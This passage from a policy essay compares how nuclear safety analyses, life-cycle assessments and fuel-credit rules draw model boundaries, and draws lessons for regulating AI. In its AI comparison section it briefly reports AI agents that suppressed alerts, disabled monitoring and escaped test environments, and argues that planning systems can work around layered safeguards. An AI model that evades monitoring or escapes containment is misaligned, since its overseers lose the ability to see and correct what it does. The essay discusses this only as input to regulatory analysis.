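Applicants may use a prescribed method, Appendix K, which fixes many of the inputs. Under the eCFR's *ECCS Evaluation Models*, they must normally assume that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power, and that fission products give off 1.2 times as much heat as a 1971 draft standard predicts. Together these two margins add about 22% to the heat (1.02 × 1.2 = 1.224). Applicants must also calculate the cladding's reaction with steam using an equation published in 1962, and assume the most damaging single failure of emergency equipment.

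A reactor company therefore has much less room than a bank to choose favourable parameters. It also cannot offset one error against another. It must report errors within 30 days if they change the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F in total, and the total ignores direction, so an error of 30 °F upwards and another of 30 °F downwards count as 60 °F.

The rule's precision also made it rigid. The NRC did not let applicants replace the prescribed inputs with realistic models until 1988, and then only if they accounted for the uncertainty. The NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* explains how to do this. The rule also covers only one kind of fuel, uranium oxide pellets in tubes made of either of two named alloys. Utilities that wanted to use a newer alloy, such as Framatome's M5, have had to ask for exemptions. Most of the limits can't be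 applied to a reactor whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt, because it has no cladding tubes.

### A short event tree

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) doesn't assume in advance which accident matters most. In an invented example, a relief valve opens to let off pressure and then sticks open, which happens on average once in 50 years (0.02 a year). The operators have a 90% chance of noticing and closing a backup valve. If they don't, the emergency pumps should start, but they fail once in 500 times. Even if the pumps start, the operators have a 5% chance of misreading the situation and turning them down too far.

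| What happens after the valve sticks | Calculation | Chance per year | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators close the backup valve | 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.018 | Safe |
| Backup valve stays open; pumps start and keep running | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.998 × 0.95 | 0.0019 | Safe |
| Backup valve stays open; pumps start; operators turn them down | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.998 × 0.05 | 0.0001 | Damaged |
| Backup valve stays open; pumps fail to start | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.002 | 0.000004 | Damaged |

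The chance of core damage is roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. Operators turning down working pumps account for 96% of that risk. An analyst who modelled only equipment would have reported 1 in 250,000. In a full probabilistic risk assessment, analysts repeat this calculation for many starting faults and use fault trees to estimate the probability at each branch.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, followed the third row of that table. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate, and its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* describes the sequence. A relief valve opened correctly but did not close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was closed, and the leak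 continued for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators saw the water level rising in one part of the system, feared that the whole system was filling with water, and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was left without water.

The official boundary partly covered small leaks, because the 1974 rule required calculations for breaks of different sizes. But the Kemeny Commission found that the NRC had concentrated on large breaks in its licensing reviews and paid too little attention to leaks of this size. The rule also defines a loss of coolant as the result of broken pipes, whereas the leak at Three Mile Island came from a stuck valve. The single failure that the rule requires analysts to assume is an equipment failure, but the pumps there worked until operators turned them down.

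The focus on large breaks left the plant unprepared for hydrogen to build up quickly. During licensing, the utility and the NRC had agreed that hydrogen would not build up significantly for weeks after a large break. At Three Mile Island, enough built up within ten hours to burn or explode, raising the pressure in the containment building by 28 pounds per square inch. Between 44% and 63% of the zirconium in the cladding had oxidised, while the limit in the prescribed calculation was about 1%.

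The fixed list still did some good. According to the Kemeny Commission, the emergency pumps would have prevented core damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not interfered with them. Almost all of the radioactive iodine also stayed inside the plant. Equipment that can cope with the largest break can often cope with a smaller one. But a small leak gives operators hours in which they can misunderstand what is happening, and bigger pumps do not prevent that.

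The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), the first large PRA of American reactors, had already modelled this kind of accident. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, ordered the study, which appeared in draft in 1974 and in final form in 1975. It found that small leaks like the one at Three Mile Island were much more likely than the large break on the official list and could have the same consequences. By 1979 American plants had operated for more than 400 reactor-years. The Kemeny Commission concluded from the study's figures that such an accident "should have been expected during that period".

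An outside review in 1978 supported the study's methods but found that it had understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. The criticism was fair, but it was a poor reason to disregard the finding about small leaks, which depended on a large difference in frequency. The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC had made no systematic use of the study when it reviewed designs. Thomas Pigford, a member of the commission, defended the industry in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*, writing that experts had already analysed and predicted this type of accident, so it gave no grounds for new fears about reactors.

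In September 1977, the same kind of valve had already stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had wrongly interfered with the pumps there too. The reactor was at only 9% power, and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC told other plants what their operators should do. The NRC also often labelled problems that affected several plants "generic", which, the Kemeny Commission complained, let it license a plant without resolving them.

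### Fukushima

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had much more say over the boundary. The regulator required protection against tsunamis, but TEPCO worked out how high they could be. The original 1960s design assumed a height of 3.1 metres. By 2008 TEPCO's defences were based on a height of 5.7 metres, according to *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011). TEPCO had calculated that height using the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method, which the government accepted as the standard.

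TEPCO's own staff had reason to doubt the figure. Greenpeace International's *Lessons from Fukushima* reports that in 2007 a company team put the chance of a tsunami of 6 metres or more at 10% over 50 years, or about 1 in 475 a year. Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear power, but it also cites published reports by the government's own safety organisation. That organisation modelled a 15-metre tsunami striking a plant with a breakwater up to 13 metres high and predicted that the plant would lose all its power.

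In 2008 TEPCO calculated that an earthquake off Fukushima like the one that struck farther north in 1896 would cause a tsunami of around 15 metres (usually given as 15.7), high enough to flood the plant's main buildings. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of about that height flooded them and knocked out nearly all the plant's power, and three reactors melted down.

Official inquiries agree that TEPCO had the estimate and put off acting on it. The International Atomic Energy Agency found that TEPCO, the regulator and others had decided more study was needed, according to a news report reposted by ICSF, a fishworkers' organisation. TEPCO took no temporary precautions in the meantime. The Japanese parliament's inquiry, NAIIC, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen. It found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching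 the level of the site could cut off all electricity.

TEPCO said the 2008 figure came from an extreme simulation that did not need to affect the plant's design. Seismologists did disagree about whether the simulated earthquake could happen there, and Japanese courts later acquitted TEPCO's former executives of criminal negligence. But uncertainty about a 15-metre tsunami was a reason to take cheap precautions in the meantime, such as installing watertight doors or putting a generator on higher ground. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) draws on the criminal investigation and trials, and concludes that managers should not override their engineers without a valid reason when lives are at stake.

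TEPCO used an approved method, left out a danger it had already calculated, and kept its plant running. This fits the definition of gaming if the company postponed action to avoid the cost or a shutdown, but not if its managers sincerely thought the estimate worthless. In either case, the outside check was weak. TEPCO presented its higher estimates to the regulator at a meeting on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. An official who attended remembered the meeting as polite and perfunctory, lasting 30 or 40 minutes.

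### Deriving the accident list from a risk model

Developers of new reactors in the United States can now use PRA to derive their own accident lists. The method comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, in a document called NEI 18-04. The NRC's *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (2020) endorses it, without significant exceptions, as one acceptable approach for reactors that are not cooled by ordinary water. These designs use such different fuels and coolants that the NRC thought a common method more practical than a common list. The applicant proceeds as follows:

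1. It builds a PRA of its design and groups similar sequences of events.
2. It sorts the groups by frequency. Sequences expected more than once in 100 years are anticipated occurrences, those between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 a year are design-basis events, and rarer ones are beyond the design basis.
3. It compares each group with a chart that permits larger radiation doses only for rarer events, and compares the plant's total risk with separate limits.
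4. It recalculates the design-basis events on the assumption that only safety-related equipment, the kind subject to the strictest requirements, is available. These become the design-basis accidents.

The applicant's probabilities thus affect which accidents are on the list. In the valve example, the sequence in which operators turn down the pumps has a frequency of 0.0000998 a year, just below the line of 1 in 10,000. If the analyst had put the chance of that mistake at 6% instead of 5%, the sequence would have been a design-basis event, and nobody can measure human error that precisely. A sequence below the line still counts towards the plant's total risk, but a regulator should look for results that cluster just under the line.

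In March 2026 the NRC completed a wider set of rules, Part 53, more than a year before Congress's deadline, as Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports. The rules took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026). Part 53 is open to any type of commercial reactor, but applicants can still use the older rules instead. Those who use Part 53 must carry out a PRA or another systematic evaluation of risk and use it to help choose the events they analyse. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), they can also propose their own measures of risk, subject to the NRC's approval. In August 2026 the NRC was still inviting comments on its draft guide to acceptable measures, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026).

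Part 53 still fixes a good deal. The eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) includes these requirements:

- The events must collectively address equipment malfunctions, human errors, hazards within the plant and external hazards.
- The applicant must analyse at least one design-basis accident by conservative, non-probabilistic methods, relying only on safety-related equipment and permitted human actions.
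- In such an accident, a person at the edge of the site's exclusion area must receive no more than 25 rem (250 millisieverts) in any two hours. The same limit applies farther out, at the edge of the low-population zone, for the whole time the radioactive cloud takes to pass. This is about 40 times an average American's yearly dose.

The plant's owner must also update the risk analysis at least every five years, under the eCFR's *Analysis requirements*. A similar duty in Japan would have made it harder for TEPCO to treat its tsunami estimate as a matter for further study.

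The rules also fix one exclusion by not requiring applicants to design the plant to withstand attacks, including sabotage, by enemies of the United States. Separate security rules cover lesser attackers, and it is reasonable to leave war to the armed forces.

### Routes missing from the model

The NRC's draft guide *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2024) covers how to find starting faults and trace the sequences that follow. Its *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* helps staff decide whether a PRA is good enough to use in a decision. A thorough search makes omissions less likely, but no reviewer can confirm that a list of faults is complete.

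Part 53 therefore also requires defence in depth, or several independent layers of protection. Designers must compensate for uncertainty, including the limits of current knowledge and of their models, and may not rely on any single feature or human action, "no matter how robust". A layer can protect against a danger nobody predicted. For example, a strong containment building holds in radioactive material whether the accident began with a broken pipe, a stuck valve or something no analyst had considered.

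The layers help much less if one event disables several of them, as happened at Fukushima. The earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment that the cooling systems needed. Defence in depth can make up for an incomplete model, but engineers need a model of floods to know which layers a flood would disable.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

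A long operating record lets people check reactor models against experience. Reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Five have suffered severe core damage, counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three units at Fukushima. That is about 1 in 4,000 reactor-years, while the usual American benchmark is no more than 1 in 10,000. This check is crude, since one tsunami caused three of the five cases and Chernobyl had a very different design. Frontier AI has no comparable check, because developers replace their models within months and nobody keeps a complete count of either use or serious failures.

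An AI model more closely resembles a new type of reactor, which also has no record of its own. But reactor analysts can often borrow failure rates for pumps and valves from other plants, and physics sets some limits. A core contains a known amount of fuel, and no pipe break can be larger than the largest pipe. AI developers have no comparable limit, so they can't choose one extreme case and expect it to cover most of the others. A PRA for an AI system would have to rely on expert guesses for many of its branches, which would make the total risk estimate easy to dispute or bias.

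Defence in depth is also weaker against a system that can plan, because such a system, unlike a flood, can look for ways around safeguards. OpenAI has reported that agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A model able to defeat one safeguard may also defeat the next, like the skilled attacker in the grid example.

The lesson of Davis-Besse is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on probabilities. A near miss there revealed the route to the accident at Three Mile Island, but the warning never reached the people who needed it. After the accident, American utilities set up an organisation to share operating experience, and Part 53 requires designers to have procedures for taking it into account. AI developers already have near misses to share, since models from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments in 2026.

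## Life-cycle assessment: system boundaries and product category rules

Analysts use life-cycle assessment to add up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. The product's emissions come from farms, mines, ships and factories in many countries, so nobody can measure the total to check the calculation, whereas engineers can eventually compare a reactor model with the record of accidents. Governments use the results much as other regulators use a safety model. For instance, a fuel may qualify for a subsidy only if its calculated emissions are below a limit, so the boundary of the calculation can determine whether it qualifies.

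### What ISO 14044 lets the analyst leave out

The main international standard, ISO 14044, dates from 2006 and leaves the boundary to the analyst. BBSQ's *FDBNS 14044:2006* (2025), a copy that the Bahamian standards bureau issued for public comment, sets out the procedure:

1. The analyst states the purpose of the study and picks a functional unit, the measured amount of service to which all the results refer, such as a kilometre of driving.
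2. The analyst makes a first list of the processes involved and sets cut-off criteria for dropping small inputs. The criteria can refer to an input's share of the product's mass, its share of the energy, or its environmental significance.
3. After collecting data, the analyst tests how much each item affects the result, and adds or removes processes accordingly.

An analyst may leave something out only if doing so doesn't significantly change the study's conclusions, and must state and explain the omission. But the standard sets no percentage for any of the cut-offs, and it warns against relying on mass alone. An analyst who ignores every input below 1% of a circuit board's mass would leave out the gold in the contacts, although mining gold is very polluting. If a company wants to claim publicly that its product is better than a rival's, the final analysis must apply all three cut-off criteria,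 and interested parties must review whether the two products are comparable.

The test for omissions is hard to apply honestly, because the analyst has to estimate a process to show that it is negligible, and the cut-off was meant to avoid that work. *System boundary selection in life-cycle inventories using hybrid approaches* (2004) points out that analysts often exclude processes they have never assessed, and typically have no scientific basis for the boundary they choose.

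### How much the cut-offs lose

Economists can estimate what a cut-off leaves out by using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Let A be the matrix of purchases per dollar of output, and Q the emissions that each industry causes directly per dollar. Total emissions per dollar, including those of all suppliers, are then

M = Q(I − A)⁻¹ = Q(I + A + A² + A³ + …)

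where I is the identity matrix. The first term of the series covers the factory itself, the second its suppliers, and the third the suppliers' suppliers. An analyst who investigates processes one by one has to stop somewhere, and so loses all the later terms.

Lenzen (2000), in *Errors in Conventional and Input‐Output—based Life—Cycle Inventories*, put this loss "on the order of 50%" in some cases. A related chapter by Lenzen, *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI*, found that even an analyst who traced about 10,000 supply chains in Australia, two steps back from the factory, would typically miss 20% to 50% of the energy used. Electricity generation was an exception, since most of its energy use is at or near the power station.

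The same cut-off can leave out a larger share of one product's impact than of another's. In this invented example, an analyst compares a plastic bottle with a glass one and counts the factory and two rounds of suppliers for each. Each round of suppliers adds 50% as much impact as the round before it for plastic, and 70% as much for glass.

| Bottle | Factory's emissions | Emissions counted | True total | Share missed |
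|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic | 100 g | 175 g | 200 g | 12.5% |
| Glass | 75 g | 164 g | 250 g | 34% |

The glass bottle appears slightly cleaner but is 25% worse. A regulator could require every manufacturer to stop its assessment at the second round of suppliers, but the results would only look comparable.

Input-output tables also introduce errors, because they group together products as different as navy ships and aluminium dinghies and usually assume that foreign factories resemble domestic ones. Lenzen estimates the resulting error in total energy use at about 10% to 20%. These errors partly cancel out when an analyst adds up many inputs, whereas a cut-off always lowers the total.

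The 50% figure depends on how the error is estimated. In *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input‐Output Analysis*, Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018) note that most estimates compare a study with an artificially constructed "complete" system, and that different ways of constructing this system give substantially different answers. They also found that stricter cut-offs reduce the error only a little, so a regulator can't solve the problem by lowering the permitted percentage.

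### Corn ethanol and the land it displaces

One dispute over life-cycle boundaries concerns ethanol made from corn. Burning ethanol releases about as much carbon dioxide as burning petrol, but the corn took carbon out of the air as it grew, and analysts subtract that amount. On this basis, ethanol's greenhouse gas emissions were about 20% lower than petrol's in GREET, a widely used American fuel model.

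*Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases* (Searchinger et al., 2008) objected that this calculation counted the benefit of using land for fuel but not the harm. If refineries buy corn that would have fed animals, someone has to grow more feed elsewhere, and may clear forest or grassland to do it. Analysts call this indirect land-use change. Many earlier studies had mentioned it but left it out of their calculations because it was hard to quantify.

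Searchinger and colleagues used a model of world farming to project what would happen if American corn ethanol rose by 56 billion litres a year:

1. Refineries would use the corn from 12.8 million hectares. A by-product of distilling would replace about a third of the lost animal feed.
2. The price of corn would rise by 40%, so people would eat slightly less meat and farmers would never replace some of the grain.
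3. American corn exports would fall by 62%. Farmers abroad would make up the difference, generally with lower yields, so they would need more land per tonne.
4. In total, farmers would bring 10.8 million hectares into cultivation, including 2.8 million in Brazil. Each hectare would release the equivalent of 351 tonnes of carbon dioxide on average.

That comes to about 3.8 billion tonnes. Over 30 years, the extra ethanol would supply about 35.6 trillion megajoules (at 21.2 megajoules a litre), so the total works out to roughly 106 grams per megajoule. The published figure is 104. Adding it raised ethanol's emissions from 74 to 177 grams per megajoule, compared with 92 for petrol, which turned a 20% saving into a 93% increase.

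The choice of 30 years matters too, because most of the clearing happens at the start while the savings accumulate slowly. They calculated that ethanol's savings would take 167 years to offset the carbon released from the cleared land. Even with higher crop yields, half the emissions per hectare and cleaner refineries, it would take 34 years.

Later estimates are mostly much lower, partly because newer models assume that farmers will get more out of existing fields and clear less forest. The table keeps the 2008 figures for everything else and changes only the land-use figure. (The comparison is rough, since the sources spread the emissions over periods of 20 to 30 years.)

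| Source of the land-use figure | Land-use change, g/MJ | Ethanol's total, g/MJ | Compared with petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0 | 74 | −20% |
| European Union, value for corn | 12 | 86 | −7% |
| California, 2015 | 20 | 94 | +2% |
| UN aviation scheme, highest range | 30–40 | 104–114 | +13% to +24% |
| Searchinger and colleagues | 104 | 177 | +93% |

Ethanol's advantage disappears at about 18 grams, within the range of the later estimates. Estimates have moved in both directions. In 2022 Lark and colleagues used data on what American farmers had actually planted, and estimated that corn ethanol's emissions were probably at least 24% higher than petrol's.

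### Counting or capping an uncertain effect

Governments have dealt with this uncertainty differently. *Which rules to follow?* (Roux, Ekvall and colleagues, 2024) compared five fuel standards. California's standard, the US renewable fuel standard and CORSIA, the UN's scheme for aviation, add an estimate of indirect land-use change to each fuel's score. The EU and Britain leave it out because they consider the estimates too imprecise for individual fuels, but they cap the use of fuels from crops with a high risk of causing it. A cap limits the damage from an effect left out of the model, much as a safety margin does in a reactor.

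CORSIA combines the results of two models. If the results differ by no more than 8.9 grams per megajoule, it averages them. If they differ by more, it adds 4.45 to the lower one. Results of 20 and 50 would therefore give a score of 24.45, although their average is 35. The rule is precise and hard for a fuel producer to manipulate, but it favours the fuels for which the models' results differ most, including vegetable oils.

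The choice of standard can change a fuel's ranking. Roux and colleagues found that the EU's and CORSIA's scores for rapeseed biodiesel differ by 32 grams per megajoule, about a third of the emissions of fossil diesel. They recommend that every standard count indirect land-use change.

### The energy behind an AI prompt

AI developers have begun to publish life-cycle figures using boundaries they chose themselves. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) estimates that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 watt-hours, and the ordinary processors and memory for 0.06. Idle machines kept ready for use and overheads such as cooling each added 0.02. A narrower method, in line with existing practice, gave 0.10 watt-hours.

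Google deserves credit for publishing the larger number. The wider boundary doesn't explain the whole difference between the two estimates, though. The AI chips alone use more energy in the wide estimate than everything counted in the narrow one, so the two methods must also measure the chips differently.

Critics said the wide estimate still left out too much. It excludes the energy used to train the model and to run the networks and devices that carry the prompt. Google also published a figure for the water used to cool its data centres. Shaolei Ren, who studies the water use of data centres at the University of California, Riverside, objected that it omitted the water that power stations consume to generate the data centres' electricity. The carbon figure took account of Google's purchases of clean electricity, which can make it much lower than a figure based on the local grid's emissions.

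The functional unit is also a choice. If nine prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one uses 10 watt-hours, the median is 0.24 watt-hours but the average is about 1.2. A user who asks simple questions may care about the median, but a grid planner needs the average and the number of prompts.

Two months before Google's estimate, Sam Altman said an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. He didn't explain what that covered, so nobody can tell from the two figures which service uses less energy.

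### Rules for a whole class of products

Product category rules are meant to solve this problem. Each one specifies, for a class of products such as windows or insulation, which stages to count, which functional unit to use and how to divide emissions between a product and its by-products. A manufacturer that follows the rule can publish an environmental product declaration, which is an independently verified summary of the product's life-cycle assessment. Builders use these declarations to choose materials.

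Organisations called programme operators publish the declarations and write many of the rules. Europe has at least 18 of these operators, mostly national. For construction, the European Committee for Standardization wrote a common core rule, EN 15804, but operators add their own requirements. The EU has a parallel scheme, the Product Environmental Footprint, with its own category rules. In the scheme's pilot phase, from 2013 to 2018, more than 280 companies tested the method and developed rules for their own products.

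A shared rule makes declarations more comparable. In 2017 Gelowitz and McArthur compared declarations for insulation, flooring and cladding. They found that 3% to 12% of declarations under the same rule were not comparable with each other, against 73% to 87% of those under different rules for the same kind of product. However, about four-fifths of the declarations lacked some information that the international standard requires.

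Researchers have also measured how much the choice of rule can change a result. They modelled one triple-glazed window from an imaginary Danish factory under the rules of four operators. The table gives the window's climate impact for 25 years of use, with ordinary grid electricity.

| Rules | Assumed life of the window | Climate impact compared with the base case |
|---|---|---|
| EPD Denmark, core rule only (base case) | 25 years | – |
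| EPD Denmark with the European window rule | 30 years | −17% |
| IBU (Germany) | 50 years | −43% |
| EPD Norway | 25 years | Within 10% |
| EPD International (Sweden) | 25 years | Within 10% |

The German result is so low because it assumes that a window lasts 50 years, so 25 years of use counts as only half a window. Washing takes the same amount of water either way, so the total falls by slightly less than half. IBU's 50 years is a default for manufacturers that can't determine the lifespan themselves, so they can report a lower impact than if they had found a shorter lifespan.

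The operators also disagreed about a true boundary, since the Norwegian rules count the factory's machines and buildings and the Swedish rules exclude them. This made little difference to the window's results. The large effect came from a number inside the model, as it did with the banks. The window was hypothetical, and nobody has shown that manufacturers pick an operator for its favourable rules, but they could, because the four operators have agreements to recognise one another's declarations.

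The differences can be larger where no category rule exists. Researchers who applied the EU's footprint method to biogas from food waste got results that differed by a factor of six, because the method's general guide could be read in two ways on which fossil fuel emissions the biogas replaces. The EU's renewable energy law specifies its method in much more detail, so two analysts are more likely to get the same result. But the law leaves indirect land-use change out of a fuel's score, so the figure they agree on can omit much of the harm.

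### The clean-fuel tax credit

The argument over ethanol's boundary eventually reached the US Congress. A 2022 law created a tax credit for clean transport fuel, known as section 45Z. Fuels that emit 50 kilograms or more of carbon dioxide equivalent per million British thermal units get no credit. Below that threshold, the credit rises steadily as emissions fall, reaching $1 a gallon at zero emissions if the producer meets wage and apprenticeship rules (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2025).

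Under the original law, officials could count emissions from indirect land-use change. The "One Big Beautiful Bill Act" of July 2025 prohibits this, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's summary, *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025). Suppose a refinery's ethanol scores 45 kilograms with land-use change and 35 without it. Its credit rises from 10 cents a gallon to 30 cents, even if the refinery and its farmers change nothing. For a refinery that makes 100 million gallons a year, the increase is worth $20 million a year.

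Supporters have a serious scientific argument. Nobody can observe indirect land-use change, because a cleared field in Brazil doesn't show whether American ethanol, Chinese demand for pork or a new road caused the clearing. Analysts have to infer the connection from economic models, whose estimates for corn in the table above differ almost ninefold. The EU left the effect out of individual scores for much the same reason. Ethanol groups add that rising yields have met much of the extra demand for corn, and that a refinery can't control what farmers on another continent do.

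Their practical reasons concern investment and domestic farming. All Ag News' *45Z Update Advances Biofuel Market Certainty For Farmers* reports that biofuel groups say the change better recognizes crops grown in the United States and makes the credit more predictable. Growth Energy, an ethanol trade group, urged the tax authority to finish its rules quickly and to let producers use the existing guidance, with adjusted land-use figures, until then.

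Taxpayers for Common Sense objects that the lower standard makes corn ethanol and other fuels from food crops eligible for public money. Clean Air Task Force's *H.R. 1 expands 45Z clean fuel production credit for conventional biofuels* (2025) calls the exclusion one of the law's most significant changes to the credit. The economists Gammans and Wang, in *The Economics of 45Z Under the One Big Beautiful Bill*, say the exclusion makes American ethanol and soy-based diesel more competitive. They are also concerned about investment certainty and about another change, which restricts the credit to fuels made from North American crops.

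Uncertainty is a weak reason to count the effect as zero. Every estimate for corn in the table is above zero, so even the EU's 12 grams would probably be closer to the truth than zero. The EU also leaves the effect out, but it caps crop-based fuels, whereas the American credit has no volume limit. A low official estimate would have given producers the same predictability as zero.

The credit also shows that a fixed boundary can be influenced. No refinery can draw its own boundary, because every producer has to use the government's model. But this gives the whole industry a single decision to lobby over, as the EU's list of risks did for AI developers. In 2025 everyone involved knew that removing land-use change would help corn and soy.

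In February 2026, the IRS published draft regulations for the clean fuel production credit that forbid emissions scores below zero, except for fuels made from animal manure (IRS, *Section 45Z Clean Fuel Production Credit*, 2026). On 12 June, the Energy Department released a revised version of its emissions model, which leaves out emissions from indirect land-use change for fuel produced after 2025 (KPMG, *DOE releases revised 45ZCF-GREET model used in computing clean fuel production credit*, 2026). A refinery that buys the same corn and burns the same gas in both years can therefore report lower emissions for 2026 than for 2025.

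## Combining a required minimum with boundaries the modeller must justify

Congress set the same boundary for every ethanol refinery, while analysts using ISO 14044 can draw their own. A regulator can also combine the two approaches by requiring a minimum scope and letting the modeller choose and justify what to include beyond it. The economic theory of delegation helps to judge this arrangement. It describes a principal (here the regulator) that depends on an agent (the modeller) who knows more but wants something slightly different. The principal can't pay the agent to be honest, so it decides in advance which choices to permit, and the agent picks one.

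Bengt Holmström introduced the problem in 1977, and *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) summarises his main result. The best set of permitted choices is an unbroken range if all circumstances are equally likely, the loss grows with the square of the error, and the agent's bias is constant. For a modeller who always wants to cover too little, that range starts at a minimum.

### A minimum against a fixed rule and free choice

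Let r be the right breadth of a safety model, on a scale from 0 (the narrowest scope that would be right for any system) to 1 (the broadest), with every value equally likely. The modeller knows r for its own system but the regulator doesn't, and the modeller prefers a breadth of r − b. The loss is the square of the error, so a model that is 0.2 too narrow has a loss of 0.04.

If the regulator fixes the breadth at one half, the average cost is

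∫₀¹ (r − ½)² dr = 1/12, or about 0.083.

If the modeller chooses freely, it picks r − b. The error is always b, so the cost is b².

Under a minimum m, the modeller picks r − b when that is above m, and m otherwise. The minimum therefore determines the breadth whenever r is below m + b, and the average cost is

∫₀^(m+b) (r − m)² dr + (1 − m − b)b² = (m³ + b³)/3 + (1 − m − b)b².

The derivative with respect to m is m² − b², so the cost is lowest at m = b. Substituting b for m gives a cost of b² − 4b³/3. This formula holds for b up to 1/2. At b = 1/2, the cost is 1/12 and the required minimum works exactly like the fixed rule.

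The table shows the breadths and costs for b = 0.3.

| Right breadth | Fixed at 0.5: cost | Free choice: breadth, cost | Minimum of 0.3: breadth, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.2, 0.09 | 0.3, 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0, 0.09 | 0.3, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2, 0.09 | 0.3, 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.5, 0.09 | 0.5, 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.7, 0.09 | 0.7, 0.09 |
| **Average over all breadths** | **0.083** | **0.090** | **0.054** |

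(A negative breadth is a model too narrow for any system. If the modeller couldn't go below 0, free choice would cost b² − 2b³/3, or 0.072. That beats the fixed rule but not the minimum.)

The minimum has no effect on systems with a right breadth above 0.6, which need the broadest models. Their modellers still leave out as much as they would under free choice. A new kind of AI system could easily be one of these, so the regulator also needs some way to push the modeller beyond the minimum.

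Squared error also penalises a model equally for being too broad or too narrow. For safety, an omission is usually worse. If being too narrow is penalised four times as heavily as being too broad by the same amount, the same calculation gives a best minimum of 0.6 instead of 0.3.

Later work changed the other conditions. A firm's bias may vary, for instance, if its wish to cut corners grows with the size of the job. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) studied biases that vary in this way. According to Ball and Gao, an unbroken range is still best if the bias changes slowly, but the principal should permit just two choices if the bias changes fast enough. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) found more generally that a range is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough, and applied this result to the regulation of a monopolist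 with private information.

### If the modeller doesn't know either

The calculation assumes that the modeller knows the right breadth, which is doubtful for a new AI system. A modeller who doesn't know it would aim for the average minus their bias, 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Under a minimum of 0.3 they would choose 0.3, with an average loss of 0.123, higher than the fixed rule's 0.083. If modellers either know the right breadth exactly or know nothing about it, the minimum of 0.3 beats the fixed rule only when at least 58% of them know.

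Raising the minimum to 0.5 solves this problem. The average loss is 0.069 if the modeller knows the right breadth and 0.083 if not, so the regulator never does worse on average than with a fixed breadth of 0.5. A regulator who doubts the modeller's knowledge should probably set the minimum at the breadth it would have chosen for a fixed rule, and let the modeller only add to it.

Ball and Gao find that when an agent can learn the truth with some effort, the principal may gain by forbidding the choice the agent would make if uninformed. With a bias of 0.1, an uninformed modeller would choose a breadth of 0.4. If the regulator bans breadths close to 0.4, the modeller has a reason to find out whether its system needs a larger or smaller one. They also show that, depending on how much effort research takes, the principal sometimes prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, because it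 can penalise the biased agent's ignorance with less harm to itself.

The regulator may not know how likely each breadth is, so He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, judge each rule by its worst case. With a bias of 0.3, no rule without randomness can keep the worst-case loss below 0.09. Free choice and the minimum of 0.3 both achieve 0.09, while the fixed rule can lose 0.25. A randomised rule lowers the worst case to about 0.081. For a modeller who prefers too little, it would always permit one broad default, forbid anything slightly narrower, and permit a range of still narrower models whose limits the regulator sets at random. McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, confirm that the results carry over to agents who prefer lower choices. The gain here is small, and a company could fairly complain if a lottery decided how much it had to model.

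### Unknown bias and several dimensions

A regulator has to estimate the modeller's bias, which nobody has measured for AI developers. Suppose it is either 0.1 or 0.3. If the regulator assumes 0.1 and the truth is 0.3, the loss is 0.063 instead of 0.054. The opposite mistake raises the loss from 0.009 to 0.015, so underestimating the bias is somewhat worse. He et al. similarly conclude that, to guard against the worst case, the regulator should set its rule for the largest bias it thinks possible. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that a single limit for everyone is best if the losses of the principal (here, the regulator) rise steeply enough as errors grow.

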